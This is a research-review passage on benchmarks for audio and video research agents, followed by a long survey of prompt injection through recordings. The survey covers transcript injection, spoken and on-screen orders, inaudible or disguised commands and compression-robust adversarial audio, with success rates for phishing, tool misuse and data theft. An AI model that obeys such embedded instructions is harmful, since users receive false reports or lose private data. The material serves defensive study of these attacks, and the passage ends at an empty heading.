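OmniGAIA's 360 tasks all include sound, either in a video or as a recording that accompanies a picture. Agents can search the web, read pages and run code. Gemini 3 Pro completed 62.5% of the tasks, compared with 13.3% for Qwen3-Omni, the best open model without special training. Li and colleagues raised Qwen3-Omni's score to 20.8% by training it on examples of successful research and on corrected mistakes. Although every task includes sound, Gemini 3 Pro made errors in using tools more often (on 35% of the tasks) than errors in hearing (14%).

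The researchers also tested whether an agent needs to hear the sound directly. They gave Gemini 3 Flash only the pictures, so it had to ask a second copy of itself about the sound. Its score fell from 51.7% to 50.0%, or by about six tasks, while its average number of tool calls rose from 4.4 to 7.6. When it received only the sound and had to ask about the pictures, its score fell to 43.3%. The small loss when it lacked the sound doesn't mean that a transcript would have been nearly as good, because the second copy could listen to the recording and answer questions about it.

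OmniGAIA may favour Gemini models. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the descriptions of sounds and images on which the tasks were based, and Gemini 3 Pro helped screen the tasks. Three human reviewers then checked each task against the recordings, which should have caught sounds that Gemini had described wrongly. But a sound that Gemini left out of its descriptions would probably never have become a question.

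None of the six tests covers podcast search. OmniGAIA comes closest, but its separate audio recordings last at most 11 minutes, and the agent receives them at the start.

### The live web or a fixed collection

All six tests use the live web. This makes them realistic, because an agent has to deal with real search engines and pages that won't open. But search results change, and a page may disappear before anyone can repeat the test. Liu, Yu and colleagues archived the pages that support VideoDR's answers, so people can still check those answers, but archiving pages doesn't preserve the search results. Liang, Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments on one day, which limits how much the web could change between one system's run and another's but doesn't help anyone who repeats the test a year later.

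A fixed collection, like the one Video-Browser searched, avoids these problems, but it can't show whether an agent would get past a login page or a blocked download. It would be better to compare search methods on a fixed collection and measure access on the live web.

Scores can also vary when the web isn't involved. Without tools, GPT-5.2 scored 40% on VideoDR in Gao and colleagues' tests and 31% in Liu, Ma and colleagues' tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 61% and 55%, respectively. Both teams appear to have used the original 100 questions, but they may have given the models different frames. Liu, Ma and colleagues limited the first view of each video to 64 frames. Grading differences or chance may also have contributed. A new agent that scores five points above a result copied from another paper may therefore be no better.

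Another risk is that an agent finds the answers to the test. GroundedVDR is public, and its instructions tell agents to read only the question and the video's details, not the answer fields in the same record. If agents could open those fields, the instructions were the only safeguard against cheating. The record also lists the correct evidence, so the agents' poor evidence scores suggest that they didn't copy from it, but it would be safer to store the answers where agents can't open them.

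### Right answers with missing evidence

Five of the six tests score only the final answer. Some of the papers also count how often agents use their tools, but an agent can search many times without opening anything relevant. Li and colleagues found that some agents called tools more than ten or twenty times on a task and still failed.

GroundedVDR instead requires agents to submit their evidence. For the video, they give start and end times and describe what can be seen or heard between them. For the web, they give the page's address and an exact quotation. The researchers listed beforehand the facts that each question requires from the video and from the web, and the grader checks how many of these the submitted evidence supports.

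Suppose an agent is asked which company will repair the street that a mayor promised, in a video, to have repaired by spring. The agent needs two facts from the video: the promise and which street the mayor points to. It also needs the company's name from the council's contract, which is on the web. If it documented the promise and the contract but not the street, it would score 50% for video evidence and 100% for web evidence. If it named the right company from memory and cited nothing relevant, it would score zero for both kinds of evidence but still get full marks for the answer.

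These are the results for four of the eight systems and for three human experts, who couldn't use AI:

| | Correct answers | Average video evidence | Average web evidence | Complete video evidence | Complete web evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 37.6% | 32.0% | 21% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58% | 40.6% | 18.2% | 26% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 43.5% | 16.9% | 24% | 4% |
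| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 20.5% | 10.6% | 7% | 1% |
| Human experts | 90% | 77.2% | 63.4% | not reported | not reported |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 76 of the 100 questions correctly but gave complete web evidence for only 8, so at least 68 of its correct answers lacked some of the required web evidence. It gave none of that evidence for 39 questions. At least 15 of those 39 answers were correct, since it answered only 24 questions wrongly overall.

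Missing evidence doesn't prove that an agent guessed. The experts also left out more than a third of the web evidence, although they had presumably done the research. Liang, Wang and colleagues looked at some correct answers with incomplete evidence and found that the agent had sometimes taken another valid route. In other cases, it had skipped the video or the web, or jumped to the answer without establishing the steps in between. They don't say how common each was. Whatever the reason, a reader of the report wouldn't have the evidence needed to check the answer.

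The researchers also examined some of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers. Sometimes it misinterpreted the video and then did careful, consistent research on the wrong person or event. Sometimes it interpreted the video correctly but connected it to the wrong thing on the web, such as another artist's work. In other cases, it found the right page but took the wrong fact from it, such as the date of a different edition. In the first two cases, the report's web sources could be genuine and agree with one another, so checking only those sources wouldn't reveal the mistake.

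GroundedVDR doesn't score timestamps separately. An agent's times don't have to match the annotators' exactly, as long as the passage supports the required fact. This is fair because two people might choose slightly different starting points, but it means GroundedVDR doesn't measure how often a timestamp would take a reader to the right moment.

### Who marks the answers

All six tests use a language model to grade answers, because a correct answer can be written in many ways. A program that looked for an exact match would reject "the 1990s" if the answer key had "1990 to 1999". A language model can mark the two as equivalent, but it can also make mistakes, and the reviewers who checked Liang, Wang and colleagues' questions had to allow for grading errors.

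The choice of grader matters most when the grader is closely related to one of the systems being tested. GPT-5.6 Terra graded GroundedVDR and was also one of the eight systems tested. It gave itself only 47%, so it evidently didn't inflate its own score by much, but it might still have scored GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company, too highly. Qwen3-VL-30B graded VideoDR-Bench. Fang and colleagues had used the same model to reward correct answers while training their own agents, so those agents may have learned to write answers that it marks as correct. Having people regrade a sample of the answers would show how much these connections affected the scores.

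Small tests also make scores less certain. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way with 100 questions, and about four with 500. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on GroundedVDR is probably real, but the order of Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Opus 4.8 could easily change with another hundred questions.

Five human participants averaged 40% on VideoDR, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro, while experts scored 90% on GroundedVDR, well above every agent. The two benchmarks used different questions and different people, which could explain the contrast, so neither result shows how agents compare with humans in general.

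### Checking confidence

A reader can't check every claim in a long report, so it helps if the agent's stated confidence is reliable. Calibration error measures how far that confidence is from the agent's accuracy. In a common version, researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups.

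Suppose an agent answers ten questions. It says it is 90% sure of five answers and 30% sure of the other five, and three answers in each group are right. Accuracy is 60% in both groups, which differs from the stated confidence by 30 points each time, so the calibration error is (5/10 × 30) + (5/10 × 30) = 30 points. Without the groups, the calculated error would be zero, because the agent's average confidence and overall accuracy are both 60%.

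A low calibration error doesn't make an agent useful. If it were 60% sure of every answer and got 60% right, its error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help a reader decide which answers to check. Measuring calibration error reliably also takes many questions. If researchers divide 100 answers into ten equal groups, one answer changes a group's accuracy by ten percentage points.

GroundedVDR has agents state their confidence, but none of its four main scores uses it. The Video-Browser tests did report the gap between confidence and accuracy, and other tests of research with recordings should too.

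### What a test of coverage would report

A sound test of coverage would start with questions whose answers are in known recordings, and would follow each recording through four stages. The numbers in this table are invented, for a test with 100 questions that each depend on one recording:

| Stage | What counts as success | Recordings | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | The right recording appears in the agent's search results | 50 | 50% |
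| Opened | The relevant passage reaches the model as sound, images or a transcript | 40 | 80% |
| Correctly read | The agent correctly reports what the passage says or shows | 28 | 70% |
| Correctly cited | The report links the claim to the right recording and the right moment | 21 | 75% |

In this example, the agent loses the most recordings during search, so a better search tool would be the first thing to try. If the agent still answered 45 questions correctly, at least 17 of those answers didn't come from a correct reading of the recording. A test that graded only the answers would give the agent 45%, more than twice the share of questions whose evidence a reader could check.

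Each stage needs a different check. For the first, the agent's search log shows what it found. For the second, testers have to inspect what the model received, because a tool can report success after fetching only the text around a video. Someone who knows the recording can judge the third stage. For the fourth, someone has to follow the link and play the passage. Another recording that contains the same evidence should also count.

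Results should also be reported separately for speech, pictures and other sounds. Otherwise, an agent that reads lecture transcripts well could get a good overall score without ever managing to open a podcast. Recordings that contain instructions meant for the agent need a different test, because the agent may find, open and read them perfectly and then follow those instructions.

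## Can speech or on-screen text in a recording give an agent orders?

In tests, some models have followed instructions written in a video's transcript, spoken on its soundtrack or shown on screen. Some models almost never obey and others almost always do, and the rate also depends on whether the instructions arrive as text, sound or pictures. Most of these are perceptible injections, meaning that a person could hear or read the words.

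### Where the words can go

| Place | Who can put words there | How they reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Title and description | The uploader | As text, in search results and on the recording's page |
| Comments | Any viewer who can post | As text, if the agent's page tool returns them |
| Captions or published transcript | The uploader | As text |
| Spoken words | Anyone whose voice is on the recording | As text after speech recognition, or as sound in a native model |
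| Text in the picture | The uploader, or anyone who can get a sign in front of the camera | In sampled frames, or as text if software reads the screen |
| A short inserted clip | The uploader, or somebody who posts an edited copy | By the same routes as the rest of the sound and picture, if sampling doesn't skip it |

An agent can see a title in the search results before it opens anything. Comments are less certain to reach it, because many sites load them with JavaScript, which some page tools can't run.

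Someone other than the uploader can put an instruction in a recording. A caller to a phone-in programme could speak one, and somebody standing behind a reporter could hold one up on a placard. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about still images, that an attacker who can place text in the scene needs no access to the text a user or developer types. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) describes images more generally as carriers for instructions. A sampled video frame is a still image, so a video can carry instructions too if the sample includes a frame in which the words are legible.

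### The genie in the transcript

In 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that ChatGPT could follow instructions placed in a video's transcript. He described the test in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red. He added instructions to the end of the transcript of one of his own YouTube videos and asked ChatGPT to summarise the video. ChatGPT printed the message specified in the transcript and began telling jokes as a genie. At the time, ChatGPT relied on plugins, add-ons that connected it to outside services. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, the plugin Rehberger used, VoxScript, read both transcripts and descriptions.

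Rehberger didn't have to change the picture or the sound. Anyone who watched the video without captions would have seen an ordinary trailer.

The programmer Simon Willison linked to the post in his blog entry *15th May 2023* and called it the first attack on a ChatGPT plugin that he had seen in the wild. Rehberger also tried Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, but the injection failed only because Bard couldn't load the transcript. Bard made up the video's contents instead.

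In a later post, *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, Rehberger described the early demonstrations as mostly amusing and harmless. He explained how an injection that arrived through one plugin could reach private data held by another, and how the developers fixed it. One demonstration on a 2023 model doesn't establish a success rate, though, and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Measuring obedience

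Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in *ARGUS* that does give rates for images, video and audio. Each test item pairs a user's question about a piece of media with an instruction that an attacker has added to that media. For video, the researchers turned the written instruction into a three-second clip and inserted it at the beginning, middle or end. For audio, a synthetic voice read the instruction aloud at one of the same three points. For images, they put the instruction in a block of text beside the picture, without covering any of it.

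In the final test, the instruction told the model to disregard its other instructions and print a string of ten random characters. There were 1,000 items for each medium, and the researchers used three measures:

- Attacker instruction accuracy is the share of answers that contain the attacker's whole string. These are the trials in which the model fully obeyed.
- Attacker instruction following rate also counts partial obedience, which here means reproducing at least eight of the ten characters in a row.
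- User instruction accuracy is the share of answers that contain the expected answer to the user's question. With an injection present, this is the model's utility under attack.

An answer can count as both obedient and correct, because a model may print the string and then answer the question.

The paper also proposes a defence, as does *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same benchmark. These are both papers' results for models without a defence. "3B" and "7B" mean roughly three and seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

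| Model | Medium | Correct, no injection | Correct, with injection | Fully obeyed | Fully or partly obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Audio | 60.6% | 25.9% | 8.5% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Audio | 66.6% | 32.3% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | Audio | 65.7% | 45.6% | 12.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Audio | 49.7% | 28.2% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Video | 38.0% | 20.2% | 26.9% | 29.0% |
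| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Video | 38.3% | 27.4% | 16.3% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Video | 37.6% | 25.4% | 28.2% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video | 45.6% | 41.8% | 15.4% | 16.8% |

Every model tested on video fully obeyed the attacker more often than any model tested on audio. But results for still images don't carry over well to video. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B fully obeyed only 4.6% of the instructions in images, about a sixth of its rate for video. Layout may explain the difference, because the text appeared beside the picture in the images but alone on the screen for three seconds in the videos.

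### Spoiled without being obeyed

The obedience rates understate how much the injections damaged the audio answers. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered 606 of the 1,000 audio questions correctly without an injection and 259 with one, so at least 347 answers went from right to wrong. The benchmark counted the model as following the attacker, fully or partly, in only 184 trials. On at least 163 questions, then, the injection turned a right answer wrong without producing even partial obedience. For the 7B version, the figure is at least 219.

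The video results don't support this conclusion. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B lost 178 correct answers on video but obeyed the attacker at least partly in 290 trials, so obedience could account for the whole loss. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only 38 correct answers while fully obeying 154 times, so it must often have obeyed and still answered the user correctly, or obeyed on questions it would have got wrong anyway.

Hong and colleagues also replaced the injected speech with silence to measure how much it influenced the 3B model's choice of words. The model's most likely next token changed at 67% of the positions in its answers, compared with 43% for video and 20% for images. The injected speech evidently influenced far more of the output than just the attacker's string.

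Some of this influence may come from the added sound itself rather than from the model treating the speech as an order. The audio questions are about everyday sounds, and an added voice changes what the recording contains. If a user asks whether anyone speaks in a recording of rain, the added speech changes the correct answer without changing the answer key. Comparing the results with those for a harmless sentence in the same voice would show how much of the damage comes from the instruction.

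Attack success rate can understate the harm to a research agent's user. If an evaluation counted only full obedience, audio attacks on the 3B model would have a success rate of 8.5%, even though the user would have lost more than half of the correct answers.

The benchmark is very different from real research, however. Each model received the recording directly, so it never had to search, choose among sources or write a report. Each item has one question and one bluntly worded instruction, and anybody who played the recording would notice the interruption. An attacker who tailored the wording to a particular model might succeed more often, and a larger model might be much better at resisting.

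### A written order at the end of a video

Cui, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FCMBench-Video*, tested larger models with a more natural-looking attack. Their benchmark is about credit checks, in which an applicant films documents such as bank statements and a model reviews the video, which lasts 20 to 60 seconds. The attack used a written instruction to disregard the documents and approve the application. The researchers filmed it in the same handheld style as the documents and added two seconds of this footage to the end of each video.

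Here, attack success rate is the share of cases in which the instruction changed the model's decision. The researchers asked for the decision in two ways, either directly or after a written analysis. These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Chinese documents, direct | Chinese documents, analysis first | English documents, direct | English documents, analysis first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
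| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.2% | 45.0% | 0.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.9% | 18.9% | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 43.5% | 39.6% | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% | 62.6% | 61.1% | 77.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 96.9% | 76.9% | 60.8% | 56.4% |

The two newest models, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B, resisted the attacks best overall. Recognising documents well did not by itself protect a model. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was third best at recognising the Chinese documents but had the highest attack success rate on them when deciding directly.

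Asking for an analysis first lowered the attack success rate for some models and raised it for others. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 12.2% to 45.0% on the Chinese videos. This matters for research agents because they normally reason at length before they write. The effect can't be judged from Qwen3.5-27B, which always reasons before answering, even in the "direct" test.

Cui and colleagues call the test a stress test, not a pure measure of resistance to injection. The instruction always came last, so a model could have given it too much weight because it was the most recent thing on the screen. The models also received the videos in different ways, but even the slowest sampling rate listed, one frame every two seconds, should have caught the clip. Kimi-VL had one of the highest attack success rates, 100% when asked for an analysis, but that figure is hard to interpret because the model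 returned nothing for about 90% of its reasoning tasks.

A decision to approve or reject is also easier to count than a change in a research report. An agent that obeyed a similar instruction in one video might still have five other sources that contradicted the video.

### The same words as text, picture or sound

Both benchmarks put instructions in the picture or the sound. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same instructions would work better as text by giving models documents containing injections in different forms. In one test, models had to answer questions about a document in which an attacker had planted a request to use a tool, such as one for transferring money. The attack counted as successful if the model issued a command to use that tool, even with the wrong details.

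| Model | Document as text | Document as an image | Document read aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 64.3% | not tested |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 27.3% | not tested | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 50.5% | not tested | 15.8% |

Putting the attack in an image instead of text never made it more successful, and usually made it much less successful. The models could still read the images. When the researchers gave six of them a single harmless instruction, they followed it nearly every time in either form. But when an image and a text gave conflicting instructions, the models were 2 to 300 times more likely to follow the text.

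Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training. Developers teach models to follow instructions mainly with written examples, whereas images and speech mostly appear in training as material to describe or transcribe. Two further experiments support this explanation. Instruction training raised the share of injections that the open model Qwen3.5-9B obeyed from 2.4% to 69.0% in text, but only from zero to 4.8% in images. Training three models on harmless instructions in images then raised the success rate of image injections by 13 to 19 percentage points. Models that learn to operate computers from screenshots may therefore become easier to command through images.

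This means that transcribing a recording may well make a plainly spoken order more effective, even though it can filter out some hidden signals. A cascaded pipeline passes the order to the model as text, the form that models are most likely to follow, while a native model would receive it as sound. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers had a synthetic voice read out documents and didn't compare real recordings with their transcripts. Speech recognition could also garble an instruction, although it makes few errors with a clear voice.

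When attackers had time to adapt, the benefit of using images instead of text depended heavily on the model. The researchers pooled attacks on a set of banking tasks from two automated methods and seven human experts, and counted a task as compromised if any attack worked. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised on 97.6% of tasks with text but only 9.5% with images, and GPT-5.4 mini on 83.3% and 31.0%. The difference was small for GPT-5.5 (19.0% and 16.7%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (14.3% and 11.9%). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was compromised on nearly all of the tasks in both forms. A persistent attacker may therefore compromise even a model that resists nearly every standard attack, and with some models an instruction in an image works almost as well as one in text.

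### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish some injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, resisted injections better than its predecessor in coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the later Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external injection benchmark.

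These results are only partly relevant to recordings. Claude takes in text and images, so a spoken instruction can reach it only through a transcript, and the relevant measure is its resistance to injected text. Tests of computer use are probably also relevant to on-screen text, because such agents work from screenshots. But Anthropic lists coding, computer use and browser use as the settings for its tests of adaptive attackers, and none of these tests transcripts, soundtracks or video frames. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers less, with a single section on known attacks through connectors, the links between ChatGPT and outside services.

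The gap matters most for models that accept sound and video directly, as Google's Gemini models do. Outside researchers have found that Gemini 3 Pro resists some attacks much better than others. It almost never followed the written order at the end of Cui and colleagues' English videos when it had to decide directly. But in *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed an attacker's spoken commands into a user's spoken requests, using synthetic voices for both, and the model followed 69.1% of the commands on average. Some commands were disguised or inaudible to people.

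## Can a recording carry instructions that people do not notice?

A recording can carry instructions that people do not notice, at least when a model takes in sound directly. Researchers have altered recordings so that a model does what an attacker wants, while a listener hears ordinary speech or music with a slight echo. The best results require detailed knowledge of the model or a closely related one, and come from tests on models and voice agents, not on research agents. Hidden changes to video can also mislead models, but the published attacks mostly change what a model sees instead of giving it instructions.

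### How a model can respond to what a listener ignores

A native model works from the sound itself, and one second of digital sound commonly contains 16,000 or more measurements. If an attacker changes each one slightly, a listener may notice only that the voice seems to be in a slightly different room. But if the effects of these changes on the model's calculation add up instead of cancelling out, they can make one answer far more likely than another.

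Random noise added to a recording rarely works as a hidden instruction because its effects on the model mostly cancel out. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and can use them to calculate changes whose effects don't cancel out. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

The altered sound can make the model begin its answer with a sentence the attacker chose, even if the sound contains no hidden words. A model's output influences what it writes next, so once it has written that it will run a search or that it can't help, it tends to continue accordingly.

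Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues published the first proof of concept in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023). They attacked the open models LLaVA, which accepts images, and PandaGPT, which accepts images and sound. When a user asked PandaGPT to describe one altered sound clip, it produced a phishing message meant to lure the user to a fraudulent website. Another clip made it mention Italy in its replies. The models could still discuss what was in the altered images and sounds.

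Bagdasaryan and colleagues had first tried adding the instructions openly, as text in an image or speech in a recording, and neither model followed them. A model that does not follow spoken instructions can still be vulnerable to a hidden signal. However, the researchers gave only a few examples and no success rates. They also did not limit how much they changed the files or try to make the changes hard to notice. When the attack was meant to influence the rest of a conversation, the attacker's instruction appeared in the model's first reply, where the user could read it.

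### AudioHijack

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues tested the idea much more thoroughly with an attack called AudioHijack. The attacker can alter only the recording and doesn't know what the user will ask. The researchers tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming that the recording is empty or that the model can't hear it
- refusing a harmless request
- giving false information
- passing on a phishing link
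- adopting a different persona
- misusing tools, for example to download a file or send an email

The attack was tested on 13 open models, with requests that had not been used to prepare it. Its average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on what the attacker wanted. An attempt counted as a success only if the model misbehaved as the attacker intended, not if it merely printed the attacker's text.

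The average success rate was lowest for a two-step task: reading the user's calendar and then emailing the entries to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini, one of the three models that could use tools, completed it in only 59% of trials because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

SpeechGPT was much harder to hijack than the other models, with attacks succeeding 15% to 42% of the time. It uses the discrete-token design, but its catalogue has only 1,000 entries, while two other models with this design have more than 16,300. The researchers think the small catalogue makes attacks harder because many slight changes to a sound would leave it matched to the same entry.

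VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes repeated the attacker's false statement but corrected it later in their responses. When a model does this during research, the falsehood may do little damage to the final report.

An attack is harder when the attacker doesn't know the user's request, but it can still succeed. On Voxtral-Mini, signals prepared for one request worked only 18% to 65% of the time with other requests, while signals prepared for a range of requests worked more than 77% of the time. The length of the request made little difference, although success fell slightly for spoken requests of over 100 tokens. A research agent may give its model thousands of tokens of plans, web pages and transcripts along with the recording, and this test doesn't show how well the attack would work with that much added text.

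Chen and colleagues describe the altered audio as imperceptible. They disguised the changes as the natural echo of a room, then compared the result with an echoed version of the original, so their measurements leave out the effect of the echo itself. The remaining difference typically had less than a seven-hundredth of the recording's energy, and altered speech scored 3.16 on a standard quality scale that goes up to about 4.5. Both figures come from formulas rather than listening tests. Someone who knew the original might notice the echo, but would have little reason to suspect an attack.

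### Attacking a model without seeing inside it

The researchers also attacked three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral AI, without access to their internal parameters. They prepared the signals on open models and tested only those that had worked there. The results therefore show how well successful attacks transfer to other models, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

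| Misbehaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming not to hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing a request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| False information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers had prepared the signals on open models closely related to the first two agents, and the average success rates against those agents were 75% and 72%. Against Voxtral Small, which processes sound with the same component as Voxtral Mini but has a different, larger language model, the average was 45%. Phishing links transferred worst, probably because the model has to reproduce an address exactly.

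Chen and colleagues say that signals made for one model still don't transfer well enough to others, especially between different families of models. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) found that signals made for one of their three models didn't work on the other two without being prepared again. An attacker would therefore need to know which model the agent uses and have a closely related open model. Google publishes both open Gemma models and closed Gemini models, but the AudioHijack tests don't show whether a signal made for one would affect the other.

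### A few seconds in a long recording

Most of the AudioHijack tests used 15-second clips. To test longer recordings, the researchers altered only 15 seconds of each. They used Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, and tried to make it claim that it couldn't hear the audio.

| Length of recording | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
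| Success | 97% | 85% | 76% | 73% | 63% | 58% |

Doubling the altered part to 30 seconds raised success in the ten-minute recordings to 89%, with 95% of the recording still unchanged. The earlier decline suggests that the unaltered sound weakens the effect of the attacker's signal on the answer, and the rise suggests that an attacker can make up for this by altering more of the recording.

The researchers' hardware couldn't handle recordings longer than ten minutes, so they didn't test an hour-long lecture or a two-hour council meeting. They also tested only one model and one fairly simple misbehaviour. A long recording may offer less protection if an agent loads only short passages, as Gemini's newer video mode can. The agent might miss the altered seconds, but if it loaded them, they would have much less ordinary sound around them.

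The amount of text a signal can make a model produce also seems to be limited. In a small test with three music clips, Roh and colleagues found that their attack worked reliably when the target text was short, less reliably at 15 to 20 words, and not at all at 32 words. An attacker would struggle to make a model write a paragraph of a report this way, but a short false statement or an order to run a search would fit within the limit.

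### Commands under a live conversation

An attacker who can't see inside a model can still disguise actual words. *Piggybacking on Perception*, the July 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, tests this with 2,160 audio samples and 11 agents, each built on a different model. While a user speaks a harmless request, the attacker's command plays at the same time. The researchers used ten kinds of disguise, which fall into three groups. These averages are calculated from their results for each one:

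| Disguise | What a person might notice | Gemini 3 Pro | All 11 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pitched too high to hear | Little or nothing | 89% | 76% |
| Distorted or whispered speech | Noise or other odd sounds | 55% | 34% |
| Fast, foreign or dialect speech | A voice they may not understand | 80% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall rate of the 11 models, 69.1%, and the average was 49.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 27.0%, but it wasn't necessarily more secure. Without any attack, it carried out only 42% of users' requests correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so it may have failed to carry out the attacker's instructions because it is worse at following instructions in general.

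The attacks also interfered with users' own requests. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on these fell to 41%. Both sets of results come from a sandbox, a closed test environment where the agents' commands had no real consequences. The researchers caution that a real product might not carry out the same actions.

They also tested whether 20 volunteers from their laboratory noticed the attacks on a commercial smartphone with a voice assistant. The inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time. Volunteers rarely noticed these, but often noticed the distorted commands. When commands were in dialect, volunteers might hear a voice without understanding what it said. In a separate demonstration, an inaudible attack made the phone share its user's live location.

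These results apply only partly to a research agent that retrieves a file. A voice assistant takes commands through its microphone, so it has to distinguish its user's voice from others. A research agent usually receives the user's request as text and the recording separately, as material to study. The model may still treat instructions in the recording as part of the request, but it doesn't have to separate the attacker's voice from the user's.

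Attacks that use inaudible sound work least well in downloaded recordings. Some of them exploit a flaw in microphone hardware that turns sound too high for people to hear into a signal the device can process, but a downloaded file doesn't pass through a microphone on its way to the model. Many models also take in only 16,000 audio samples per second, which can't represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz, and people can hear well above that. Instructions spoken quickly or in a foreign language work just as well in a podcast as in a live conversation.

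An attacker also has less need to disguise an instruction if nobody plays the recording. The user of a research agent may read only the report, so even a plainly spoken instruction could go unnoticed. Disguise mainly helps to hide the instruction from the recording's ordinary audience, the platform's moderators and any reader who checks the citation.

### When a platform compresses the sound

Platforms usually compress the recordings people upload. Formats such as MP3 and AAC save space by discarding details that listeners are unlikely to miss, and much of an ordinary hidden signal lies in those details. Roh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which compression removed such signals, and they designed their attack around the parts of the sound that compression keeps.

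Their first comparison used 50 spoken banking requests and an open model called Qwen2-Audio. The attacker wanted the model to say something it shouldn't, such as a customer's PIN. At moderate and high quality settings, these were the success rates after compression:

| Format | Conventional hidden signal | Signal designed for compression |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, used for calls and voice messages | 22–26% | 80–88% |
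| MP3 | 22–24% | 74–90% |
| AAC | 0% | 2% |

The conventional signal was prepared to withstand compression in the same way, so the new attack's advantage came from where it placed its changes. AAC compression blocked nearly all of the attacks on this model, but 54% to 66% of the banking attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni survived it. Signals hidden in music survived AAC better than those hidden in speech, with success rates of up to 84%. Heavy compression blocked more attacks, and at the lowest Opus quality, the success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni fell to between 22% and 48% for music and English speech.

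*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) reports a different pattern. It concerns jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, but includes a small test of re-encoding. The success rate on Phi-4-Multimodal stayed at 69.6% after MP3 compression. Two Qwen models were more sensitive to MP3, but 65% to 70% of the attacks on them still worked after AAC compression. Reducing the sound to 8,000 measurements a second, as in traditional telephone calls, cut the success rate to between 13% and 44% across the three models. Compression can evidently weaken a hidden signal, but how much depends on the format, the model and the attack.

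A signal designed to survive compression can be easier to hear. In the banking test, the added signal had about a quarter of the energy of the recording, compared with less than a seven-hundredth for AudioHijack. In one set of music clips, the added signal had slightly more energy on average than the music. The two papers use different measures, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Roh and colleagues say the speech remains intelligible and the music still resembles its genre, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody would notice the signal.

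AudioHijack is quieter, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it on a platform that compresses uploads. They tried to detect altered audio by resampling and filtering it, but this barely worked. They suspect that these distortions left much of the signal intact.

### When the model gets only a transcript

A signal designed for a native model should disappear in a cascaded pipeline because it contains no words to transcribe. But the speech recogniser is also a neural network, and attackers can target it instead. Roh and colleagues describe earlier studies in which researchers altered audio to control what a recogniser wrote. If this worked on a recording that an agent had retrieved, the language model would receive the attacker's words as ordinary text, the form that models in the *Render Before Reading* tests were most likely to obey. However, the words would then be in the transcript, where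 a person or a filter could find them.

Transcription may also reveal disguised speech. For example, an English-speaking listener might ignore a sentence in another language that a multilingual speech recogniser transcribes clearly. An agent that uses both the transcript and the sound can be attacked through either.

### Hidden changes to video

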